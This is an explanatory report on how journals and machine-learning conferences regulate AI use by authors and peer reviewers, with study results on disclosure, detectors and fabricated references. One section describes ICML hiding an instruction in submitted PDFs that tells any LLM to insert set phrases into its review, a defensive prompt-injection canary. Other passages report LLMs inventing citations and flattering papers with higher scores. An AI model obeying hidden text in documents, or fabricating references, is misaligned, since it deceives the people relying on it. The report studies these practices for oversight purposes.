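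These bans are not typical of Chinese journals. *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* ("Several journals issue rules on AI use"; Yue [岳], 2026) describes other journals that published rules that summer. The economics journal *Xiaofei Jingji*, for example, lets authors use AI to polish language, search the literature and tidy formatting if they disclose the tool and what they used it for. Authors must produce the research design, argument, analysis and conclusions themselves.

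### One manuscript under two policies

Suppose Marta, a lung specialist in Lisbon, writes a paper in Portuguese about a new asthma inhaler. She uses an LLM to translate it into English and to write the code for her statistical analysis. She also has an image generator draw an inflamed airway for the first figure. The JAMA Network and *PLOS Medicine* would treat her manuscript differently:

| Marta's use of AI | JAMA Network | *PLOS Medicine* |
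|---|---|---|
| Translation | Allowed, and she must disclose it in the acknowledgments | Allowed, and PLOS recommends disclosure but does not require it |
| Analysis code | Allowed, and she must describe it in the methods | Allowed, and she must disclose it, for example in the methods |
| Drawing of the airway | Not allowed | Allowed if accurate, and she must disclose it in the figure legend |

The JAMA Network would allow the figure too if it were a graph of her results and the legend gave the software's name and version. *Wutaishan Yanjiu*, if it published such work, would return the manuscript because of the translation alone.

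The statements Marta has to write also differ. The JAMA Network requires the dates on which she used the tools, which she may not have recorded. PLOS requires her to say how she checked the output. For example, she could run the code on data from a few patients for whom she had already worked out the answer by hand. Describing that check is arguably more useful to readers than giving a date, because it gives them a reason to trust the analysis.

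If one journal rejects the paper and she submits it to the other, she has to rewrite the disclosure and perhaps replace a figure. She can comply with both policies by reading each one carefully, but a researcher who copies the disclosure from her last paper could easily get it wrong.

### AI text in 5.2 million papers

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) tested whether journals' policies affected how much AI text the journals published. They classified the policies they found in January 2025 for 5,114 journals ranked in the top quarter of their fields. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI writing, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find. They then estimated the amount of AI text in the abstracts of 5,235,012 papers from January 2021 to June 2025.

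Their main method relies on the fact that LLMs favour certain words. Suppose that 1% of abstracts by people contain the adjective "pivotal", compared with 11% of abstracts by an LLM. If 3% of a month's abstracts contain it, the most likely explanation is that about a fifth of them are AI text:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%

He and Bu did this for all the adjectives at once and looked for the mixture that best fitted the observed frequencies. The method estimates what share of a large group of abstracts an LLM wrote, but it cannot identify which ones.

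The share rose steeply from 2023, with no significant difference in monthly growth between journals with and without an AI policy. The researchers found similar trends using three other methods: counting 110 words typical of AI, comparing word frequencies with those expected from 2021 and 2022, and running a sample of abstracts through a commercial detector. AI text increased fastest in the physical sciences, in journals where most papers are free to read, and among authors in countries where English is not the main language, especially China.

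The two groups of journals might look alike even if some policies had worked. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they counted a paper from the spring of 2023 as coming from a journal with a policy even if the journal adopted the policy in late 2024. Papers also take months to write and publish, so the newest policies had hardly any time to affect them.

The comparison also groups very different rules together. Almost all the policies required disclosure, and nearly 97% of the journals that did so allowed AI for writing and editing. An author who reads such a policy has no reason to stop using ChatGPT and may even feel freer to use it. A prohibition might reduce AI text, but the 27 journals that had one were too few for a separate analysis. The method also could not distinguish an abstract an LLM had polished, which most journals allow, from one it had written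 from scratch.

The main reply to the claim in the paper's title is that disclosure rules are meant to make AI use visible, not to reduce it. He and Bu themselves write that preventing it is neither practical nor necessary. We should therefore judge the rules by whether authors disclosed their AI use, and parallel growth in that use is not evidence that the rules failed.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when, by their estimate, about 40 papers contained AI text for each one that disclosed it. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in those journals, which is roughly the proportion we would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure.

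The count misses some authors who disclosed their AI use, because a few journals ask for the disclosure only in the cover letter or submission system, where readers don't see it. The full-text sample also contained too many papers from open-access publishers, because they were easier to download. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 40 to one.

A better test would compare disclosure before and after each journal introduced its rule, with other journals as a control group, as Nuijten and Wicherts did for statcheck. He and Bu checked the policies again in October 2025 and found that almost 800 more journals required disclosure than in January. Those journals would be a good place to start, since they must have introduced their rules within those nine months.

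### Asking authors directly

Authors disclose more AI use when the submission form asks about it. The JAMA Network began requiring an answer in August 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers the 82,829 manuscripts that the network's 13 journals received from September 2023 to May 2025. Authors declared AI use for 2,257 of them (2.7%), and the share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing.

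BMJ Group introduced a similar question in April 2024. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 manuscripts (5.7%) submitted to 49 of its journals by that November, according to *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues. Of those who declared it, 87% had used AI to improve their writing.

These rates are about 27 and 57 times He and Bu's 0.1%, but the form doesn't explain the whole difference. He and Bu counted published papers in every field and included the first months of 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT. The medical studies counted submissions, many of which the journals rejected, and included uses of AI other than writing. Rates in recent medical papers, which don't have this timing problem, are closer to those from the forms. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education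 Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 research articles (2.5%) published between January and July 2025. *Lexical Diffusion* found them in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in the journal *Ophthalmology Science*.

In the study by Perlis and colleagues, authors declared AI use on the journal's form for 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles that the same journal published from January 2022 to March 2025. Only 15 (0.2%) mentioned using an LLM to write or edit the text. About half of the 7,251 articles appeared before the form asked about AI, but even if all 15 came from the later half, the rate for that half would be about 0.4%.

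Part of the gap arises because Wolfrath and colleagues didn't count AI use for code and figures. Authors who declare AI use may also write weaker papers. A later analysis by Perlis and colleagues found more declarations among manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review than among those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Some authors may also have answered the question on the form but left the statement out of the paper. Since October 2026, JMIR Publications, which specialises in digital health, has avoided this problem by asking a dedicated question at submission and publishing the answer with the article, according to a note in its policy (JMIR Publications, 2023).

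Even the form probably misses most AI use. EASE's *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026) contrasts the 5.7% with earlier estimates of 28% to 76%. This comparison overstates underreporting, because surveys usually ask researchers whether they use AI in their work at all. Someone who used it for one paper in five would count as a user in the survey but would have to declare it for only that paper. Still, the gap is so large that some underreporting seems very likely. Roy Perlis, the psychiatrist who led the JAMA Network study, agreed. "We simply have to trust authors to be honest," he told MedPage Today, in a report that appears in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

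According to the same report, the share of JAMA Network submissions with a declaration had reached 5.97% by October 2025. Authors may have become more honest, or more of them may have been using AI, but we can't determine which from the declarations alone.

### Why authors stay silent

Many authors worry that disclosing AI use will hurt them. Avi Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers in the use of AI, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that this was the main reason they gave him for not disclosing it. A manuscript passes through several editors and reviewers, and one of them may dislike AI enough to recommend rejection. Researchers who trust their own use of AI often regard other people's as cutting corners. Staiman owns a company that edits and translates papers, so he has a commercial interest in the acceptance of such help, but research cited by He and Bu also describes how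 disclosure reduces trust.

Authors can reasonably fear that disclosing AI use will count against them, even if most editors are fair. Suppose disclosure raises the chance of rejection by two percentage points, while staying silent carries a one in a thousand chance of serious trouble. An author who thinks only about this paper will probably say nothing. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals rarely explain how they treat a disclosure. An author may fear that her paper will get a lower score if its prose is polished and she discloses AI use, but also that editors will wonder why she didn't use AI if her English is awkward.

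Authors are also often unsure which uses of AI they must disclose. Many journals exempt grammar and spelling but require disclosure of editing or revision, without a clear boundary between them. Suppose Marta writes, "Patients which used the inhaler had less attacks." An LLM could correct this to "Patients who used the inhaler had fewer attacks," which is plainly grammar. It could also suggest "The inhaler prevented attacks," which is shorter and clearer but turns an observation about some patients into a claim about what the inhaler did. PLOS exempts rephrasing for clarity, so whether Marta has to disclose the change depends on whether she notices that the meaning has changed.

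One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI use if he could have done the task himself. No policy described here includes that exemption. Other authors don't realise they are using AI, because companies have built it into word processors and search engines.

Full disclosure can also be a lot of work. Staiman writes that the Association for Computing Machinery asks for the complete record of AI chats related to the research. The AI declaration in the paper by He and Bu runs to several paragraphs, names the models used for each task and gives the length of the longest text processed. Few authors who only asked a chatbot to shorten an abstract will do this much work, particularly if they think nobody will check. AI statements resemble promises to share data on request, which authors also made freely and seldom had to prove.

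A journal can define grammar checking more clearly, offer a form with boxes for common uses, and promise not to show authors' answers to reviewers. Removing the stigma of using AI is harder, and a ban probably increases it. If editors publicly describe AI-polished prose as unoriginal, authors who use AI this way have more reason to hide it.

In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, an article for JMIR Publications, Leung (2026) recommends treating AI like any other research instrument and describing it in the methods section. This makes sense for Marta's analysis code, because another researcher who wants to repeat the analysis needs to know where the code came from, and a reviewer who knows this might examine it more carefully. It is less clear what a reader gains from learning that an LLM corrected her punctuation, and journals that exempt such help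 can ask for disclosure where it matters and meet less resistance.

### AI-text detectors

Journals could try to use software to catch authors who don't disclose their use of AI. An AI-text detector is usually a machine-learning model that developers train on passages by people and by LLMs until it can tell most of them apart. It gives each new passage a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to treat a passage as AI text. Some simpler detectors measure how predictable the words are, since LLMs tend to choose likely ones.

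Wolfrath and colleagues ran the articles from *JAMA Network Open* through a commercial detector, Originality.AI. They flagged an article if the program gave a probability above 50% that at least a tenth of the text came from AI. They flagged 195 of the 7,251 articles, and the monthly share rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. Only six of the flagged articles (3.1%) disclosed using an LLM for writing.

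Some of the other 189 authors were not hiding anything. Before AI tools became popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a month, and most of those were probably false alarms. If it wrongly flagged an average of 1% of articles over the whole period, about 70 of the 195 articles would be false alarms. The rise to 11.3% is much too large to be explained by false alarms, but they would make any accusation based on the detector alone very unsafe.

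The detector also failed to flag nine of the 15 articles that disclosed using an LLM. This is not a true error rate, because the LLM may have written less than a tenth of the text in those nine. He and Bu found that ZeroGPT, another detector, was less sensitive than their own method to the partial AI use common in 2023 and 2024.

How many of a journal's flags are wrong depends on who submits to it. Imagine a journal that receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of which contain a lot of AI text. Its detector catches 80 of those:

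| Rate of false alarms | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the other 900 manuscripts | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 10% of the other 900 manuscripts | 80 | 90 | 53% |

The second row may be more accurate for a journal whose authors mostly write in a second language. These authors tend to use more common words and simpler phrases, which makes their prose more predictable. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated. The detectors are now old, and the essays were much shorter than a research paper, so the figure may not apply to today's tools. Wolfrath and colleagues could not check for this bias in their own study because they had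 no reliable way to tell an author's native language.

Many second-language authors also have a legitimate reason to use AI. A detector that flags Marta's paper because an LLM translated it is correct, but she has not broken the PLOS rules. An editor needs to know what the author used AI for, and the detector only estimates where the words came from.

For these reasons, Staiman advises publishers not to buy detectors. He reports that his company is getting more requests to rewrite AI text so it no longer looks like AI. If authors expect a detector, some will pay for such a rewrite instead of disclosing, and those who can't afford it will be caught more often. According to Manusights, PLOS may still use detectors in its checks. A cautious editor can treat a flag as a reason to ask the author a question or look up the references, but not as proof.

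### Papers written mainly by AI

The rules assume that a person did the research and that AI helped. But in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

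On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into another. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero vector alone, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

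A journal that followed the ICMJE's authorship rule would have to reject this paper if it listed Claude as an author. Anthropic's researchers could sign it instead and take responsibility, but the ICMJE also expects authors to have contributed substantially to the work, and confirming a proof they didn't produce may not be enough. Under a strict reading, a correct and important paper could have no eligible author. Mathematics journals make their own rules and may find a solution. He and Bu note that one computer science conference, Stanford's Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, has by contrast required authors to list an AI system first.

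The main argument against AI authors is also weaker for formal proofs. Readers of a medical trial have to take the researchers' word that they treated 200 patients, so they need someone to hold responsible if it isn't true. A program such as Lean can check that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so readers don't have to trust the author, human or otherwise, that the proof is valid.

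A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the problem. If someone had left out the condition that the space must be infinite-dimensional and complex, the task would have been easy. A quarter turn of an ordinary flat plane moves every line through the centre onto a different line, so the centre is the only smaller part of the plane that it leaves in place. A computer would accept that proof too, but the famous problem would remain unsolved. Checking a statement of a few lines takes much less work than checking a whole proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

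Someone must also find out whether another mathematician had the idea first, give credit, and withdraw the paper if necessary. OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts, and a company can presumably also check for earlier work and give credit. A rule could require a named person or organisation to take on these duties without claiming that they wrote the proof.

Disclosure was hardly an issue in either case, because the companies wanted to advertise their models by telling everyone that AI had done the work. A mathematician hoping for tenure might instead want to hide a model's role, and a journal would struggle to find out if she submitted its proof as her own. Checking the proof by computer would show that the theorem was true, but not who had thought of it. Authorship may not matter much to readers who only want to use the theorem, but it matters a great deal to a committee deciding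 whether to hire her.

Some editors would object even to a correct proof with fully disclosed AI use. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), the policy of the leading philosophy of science journal BJPS, is deliberately restrictive, partly because the journal's editors see philosophy as something people do for other people. They want it to cultivate understanding, not merely generate truths. A mathematics editor who agreed might ask for a human author who could explain why Claude's operator works.

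## Bans on AI in peer review

Reviewers usually face stricter rules on AI than authors do, partly because the manuscript belongs to someone else. An author who pastes her own paper into a chatbot risks only her own ideas, but a reviewer who pastes in a manuscript gives a company another researcher's unpublished work, which the company may store or use for training.

Editors also want the reviewer's own judgement. Suppose a journal asks Marta, the lung specialist, to review a trial of a rival inhaler, and she pastes in an LLM's list of the trial's weaknesses. The editor could have got that list in a minute without her. If the other two reviewers do the same, the editor will think three specialists agree when all three opinions came from one model.

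ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* leaves the details to each journal, but requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI. Authors at most journals, by contrast, can use an LLM first and disclose it afterwards. Reviewers must also keep the manuscript confidential, which may rule out uploading it to a tool that can't guarantee confidentiality, unless the journal explicitly allows this. Those who use AI should tell the journal and make sure the content is valid.

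*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules at computer science conferences and two general science journals. The main computer vision conferences banned LLMs from reviewing. *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* allowed help with wording. Some conferences also let reviewers ask an LLM to explain background concepts, and a few banned no particular use but required disclosure. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a physics conference, also allows AI help if reviewers disclose it and assess the paper themselves. Confidentiality rules differ even where the permitted uses are the same. The Association for Computing Machinery's conferences forbid reviewers to share a paper's content with an LLM, while *Nature* allows it if the tool is private and secure.

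### A ban at ten cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research, which had tested software for finding duplicated images, banned generative AI in peer review in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale looked for AI text in 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to ten of the association's journals from 2021 to 2024. They used a detector from Pangram Labs, according to Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. The detector could not tell whether an LLM had written a review or had translated or edited it.

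Evanko and Di Natale tested how often the detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT's release. It flagged four (0.03%), but this test doesn't measure how much AI text the detector misses.

Detections rose quickly from the start of 2023, fell in the last quarter, after the ban, and then began rising again. The size of the fall is unclear. The abstract reports a drop of more than 50%, but its counts, 46 and 34, give a drop of only 26%. The percentage might describe the share of comments flagged, not the number. But then the journals would have had to receive about 50% more comments than in the previous quarter, and they averaged a fairly steady 1,800 to 1,900 a quarter before, during and after 2023. A mistake in one of the figures seems more likely.

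If the counts are right, the fall may have been due to chance. With about 40 detections a quarter, random variation alone would produce a difference of 12 or more about one time in five.

In any case, the drop didn't last. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 a quarter, nearly twice the quarterly number just before the ban.

The ban may still have reduced AI use. In the same year, the detector flagged 23% of abstracts, where authors could use AI if they disclosed it. But reviewers may also have less reason to polish comments that only an editor and the authors will read. A comparison with similar journals that had no ban would help separate these explanations.

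### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at annual conferences, which review full papers and can be as prestigious as journals. These conferences need many reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) obtained 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026).

In 2025 ICLR let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it, kept the papers confidential and took responsibility for what they submitted. It warned that reviewers who submitted falsehoods from an LLM could have their own papers rejected. In November Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of wordy reviews that asked for unusual statistical analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who could scan the conference's submissions for AI text. Pangram's chief executive responded the next day, according to Slashdot's *Major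 AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*.

Pangram estimated that AI had written 15,899 of the reviews (21%) in full, and that more than half involved AI. The company sells the detector, so it benefits from alarming results, but when it tested the program on ICLR reviews from 2022, the program wrongly labelled none as fully AI-generated. The 21% is therefore more reliable than the figure for any AI involvement, which includes light editing that ICLR allowed. Neither figure measures how many reviewers broke the rules, because reviewers could use an LLM if they disclosed it.

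The fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram attributed this to chatbots' tendency to flatter. But reviewers who have an LLM write their reviews may differ from the others in expertise or effort, and might have given higher scores anyway.

ICLR used detectors to choose which reviews to examine, then relied on area chairs, the researchers who supervise reviewers, to look for false claims or invented references. It did not penalise reviewers just because a detector had flagged them, which avoids punishing someone for a false alarm. This also means that a reviewer could submit an entirely AI-generated review without disclosing it and probably face no penalty as long as the review was competent.

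### A choice of two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 meeting, its organisers asked 500 past reviewers what they wanted and received 74 replies. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in their role as reviewers, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use LLMs. The organisers decided to have two policies.

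The conservative policy banned LLMs except for inadvertent use in tools such as spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper, find related work and polish the review, but not to judge the paper. For example, a reviewer could ask an LLM to explain a step in a proof, but not to summarise the paper, list its weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors (ICML).

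Authors could insist on the conservative policy, which banned LLMs in reviewing, as long as those who were also reviewers agreed to follow it too. This is sensible because it stopped authors from demanding human reviewers for their own papers while using an LLM to review other people's. Authors insisted on the conservative policy for 29% of main-track papers. Half of the main-track reviewers said they would accept either policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 16% preferred the conservative one.

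### How ICML caught reviewers

The organisers marked each submitted PDF with an instruction, invisible to human readers, for an LLM to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that, in tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

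The random choice of phrases protects honest reviewers. Suppose a person's review happens to contain seven of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both of the phrases drawn for that paper are among those seven is about one in 700 million:

(7 / 170,000) × (6 / 169,999) ≈ 1 / 700,000,000

ICML received about 53,000 reviews under the ban. If every review were like this one, the chance of wrongly flagging even one of them would be about one in 13,000. The organisers estimated one in 10,000. A detector with the false-alarm rate that Evanko and Di Natale measured would wrongly flag about 16 of the 53,000. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the marker and was commenting on it.

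The 80% figure is how often models followed the instruction, not the share of rule-breakers ICML caught. Agarwal and colleagues expected to find only some of the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gave the paper to an LLM and copied its answer into the review.

ICML found LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM. It deleted these reviews, and area chairs had to look for replacements. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because its check had flagged more than half of their reviews. Every submission had to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were nominated this way. In the heaviest penalty, ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

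### Was it fair to co-authors?

Most machine learning papers have several authors, so many people lost a paper because of something a colleague did. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions that year, so if the 497 papers were of average quality, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted.

ICML had warned authors in its *Peer-review Ethics* that if a reviewer broke the LLM policy, the conference could reject every paper she had written or co-written, whatever its merit. The penalty has some logic, because a paper gets its reviews on the understanding that one of its authors will review other papers properly. A conference also has few other penalties that volunteers would take seriously.

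But the co-authors had little chance of preventing the violation. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues urge research group leaders to be vigilant about the papers they put their names to. This is reasonable advice for problems in a paper, which every author can read. But reviews of other people's papers are confidential, and ICML told only the reviewer which policy she had to follow, so a doctoral student could hardly have checked whether her supervisor was complying.

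The penalty was also uneven, because the other 108 reviewers had no submission that depended on their reviewing and so lost no paper for the same offence. ICML could instead have barred all 506 from submitting the following year. That would have treated them more equally, and their future co-authors could at least have decided whether to wait for them. But the penalty would have taken effect later, and it might have deterred reviewers less, since a year is a long time in machine learning and they could have submitted to other conferences.

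We can't tell from the rejections alone whether the policy reduced LLM use. The marker appeared in about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, but without a similar count from 2025 we don't know whether use fell or rose. Information about the marker was public for almost the whole review period, which may have discouraged some reviewers from using an LLM and made others more careful to avoid getting caught. ICML announced the rejections in March, after these reviewers had submitted their reviews, so any effect of the punishment on reviewers' behaviour would appear mainly at later conferences.

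### The randomised trial

ICML had also planned an experiment. It randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of them would accept either policy, and all their assigned papers allowed LLM use. They learned which policy applied before writing their reviews, so the trial could show whether the rule changed their behaviour. The cancer journals' before-and-after comparison was much less able to show this.

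Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram's detector. It classed 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. A rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the difference at 7 to 19 percentage points. The detector's mistakes should affect both groups, so they are unlikely to have caused the gap.

The ban therefore seems to have reduced AI use by only about a fifth, even with a marker check and the threat of rejection. A ban with no enforcement might achieve less. The trial also excluded reviewers who had asked for the permissive policy and would probably have been the least willing to comply.

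Kim and colleagues also measured AI use with the marker check, which covered reviews under both policies, although ICML punished nobody under the permissive one. Their other measure was an anonymous survey that 1,486 reviewers and area chairs answered after the conference.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the hidden marker's phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
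| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed (randomised groups) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

In the first two rows, reviewers had largely chosen their own policy, so the differences partly reflect who chooses a ban. The three measures also measure different things. The marker detects a review only if the reviewer gave the file to an LLM and used its text. The survey depends on respondents answering honestly, and they included an unusually large share of ICML's best reviewers and none of the reviewers ICML had caught. Pangram counts texts that AI has only edited, and might flag someone who used a grammar checker, which the ban allowed.

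The survey figure is probably too low, because people have little reason to confess to something they didn't do. If it holds for all roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, about 2,500 broke the rule and ICML caught one in five of them. Those odds may worry a careful person, but a reviewer with six papers to read and a deadline tomorrow might take the risk. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed the workload or said they didn't know the limits. Not knowing the limits is a more convincing excuse under the permissive policy, where 36.5% of reviewers reported a use that the policy explicitly forbade, such as asking AI for a list of strengths and weaknesses.

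At least some people did obey. Of the 609 reviewers who hadn't used an LLM and explained why, 62% mentioned complying with the policy.

### Did the ban improve the reviews?

To compare outcomes, ICML randomly selected a tenth of the papers whose authors allowed LLM use and had them reviewed under the ban instead. It accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers were about equally confident in both groups.

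Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. The higher ratings may not mean the reviews were more useful, since an earlier experiment found that people give higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text. Kim and colleagues also found no difference in ratings when they compared the randomised reviewers on the same papers.

Using an LLM may still affect a reviewer's verdict. The trial compared two policies, and the share of reviews with AI text differed by only about 13 percentage points between them. If AI use raises a score by 0.3 points, the gap Pangram found at ICLR, the average scores of the two groups would differ by only 0.13 × 0.3, or about 0.04 points. The comparison of randomised reviewers could not rule out a difference of up to 0.07 points, so it could easily have missed one this small.

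Kim and colleagues argue that conferences may do better with clear guidance and good incentives than with strict rules they can't enforce. This may understate the effect of the ban, which did change what some reviewers did, but it's hard to show that it improved the quality of reviews. A better argument for the ban is that some authors don't want LLMs involved in judging their work, though it only partly gave them what they wanted. If each of a paper's four reviewers had a 22.5% chance of using an LLM anyway, there would be only a 36% chance that none of them did.

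### What the conferences did next

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large machine learning conference, restricted LLM use in reviews for its 2026 meeting. Reviewers in the main track could use an LLM only on specified papers, and it had to be one the conference provided (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference cited confidentiality and uncertainty about where LLMs help. Its datasets and evaluations track banned LLMs completely, and reviewers there who committed serious violations risked having their own papers rejected (NeurIPS).

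The official tool was part of another randomised experiment, this time with volunteers. For each paper, NeurIPS assigned the reviewer to work without an LLM, to use one freely or to use one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing which condition each came from. The conference logs every exchange with the tool, so the organisers can see what reviewers asked for instead of guessing from the finished text. This also solves much of the confidentiality problem, though a reviewer could still secretly use a different LLM.

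The conference could also produce an AI review openly. The AAAI artificial intelligence conference did this in 2026, adding AI-generated reviews to the human ones and leaving the decisions to people. In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported some kind of trial at ICML, and 30% opposed it. If the area chair already has an official AI review, a reviewer who pastes in another one adds very little and should be easier to spot.

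ICLR still allows reviewers to use AI but now requires much more evidence from them. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit any part of a review must also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. Senior organisers can compare the versions, and a substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation. Penalties include rejecting all the reviewer's papers and limiting future submissions.

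This gives ICLR a much better way to check whether a review reflects the reviewer's own judgement, at least when the reviewer discloses using an LLM. But it makes more work for honest reviewers. A reviewer who discloses getting help with her English has to submit her draft and the whole conversation, while one who hides the same help submits only the finished review. ICLR suggests that reviewers consider submitting their unedited thoughts without using an LLM. Many might do so if they trust area chairs not to mark them down for clumsy English.

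## Penalties for AI-fabricated references

Editors can rarely prove that an LLM wrote a paper, but anyone can check whether the articles it cites exist. Preprint servers, conferences and journals have begun to punish authors whose papers cite nonexistent articles, sometimes with bans lasting years.

### How an LLM invents a reference

An LLM writes a reference as it writes anything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Unless it has a search tool, it doesn't look anything up. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine an AI-generated reference to a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session mental health treatment. The first author listed publishes on that subject and has written papers with the two listed co-authors, so all three names are likely choices. The journal is real, the volume number fits the year and the page numbers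 fit the volume. The DOI, a code that should lead to the article, starts like the journal's other DOIs.

Naddaf and Quill also describe an experiment in which GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote six literature reviews. It fabricated nearly 20% of the 176 references, and 45% of the rest contained errors. An author can also end up with fake references by having an LLM format a bibliography and not noticing that it has changed or added entries.

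Search tools built for academics do much better. They retrieve real papers first, let the model cite only those, and use ordinary code to reject any other citation. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two such tools through a checking program, which flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. These tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, which is harder to detect.

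A fabricated reference is much better evidence than an AI detector's score. An editor can check the cited page of the journal, and a wrongly accused author can send the article. A fabricated reference shows that nobody checked that entry properly, though it doesn't prove that an LLM was involved.

A person has to check suspicious references, though, because automated searches often miss real papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a fabrication rate of 17% in survey papers about AI. The corrected rate was about 0.14%, because most of the apparent fakes came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

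### How common they are

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, made the broadest estimate so far of AI-fabricated references. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found. Some real references always fail to match, so the researchers compared the failure rate with the rate before ChatGPT. For example, if 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% have none now, they would attribute the extra 0.4% to LLMs.

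| Source of papers | Share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, these four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the method counts only invented titles and misses real titles listed with the wrong authors. The method also estimates a total without identifying which references are fake, so nobody could use it to punish an author.

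Most of the affected papers contained only a few fabricated references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period studied, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points.

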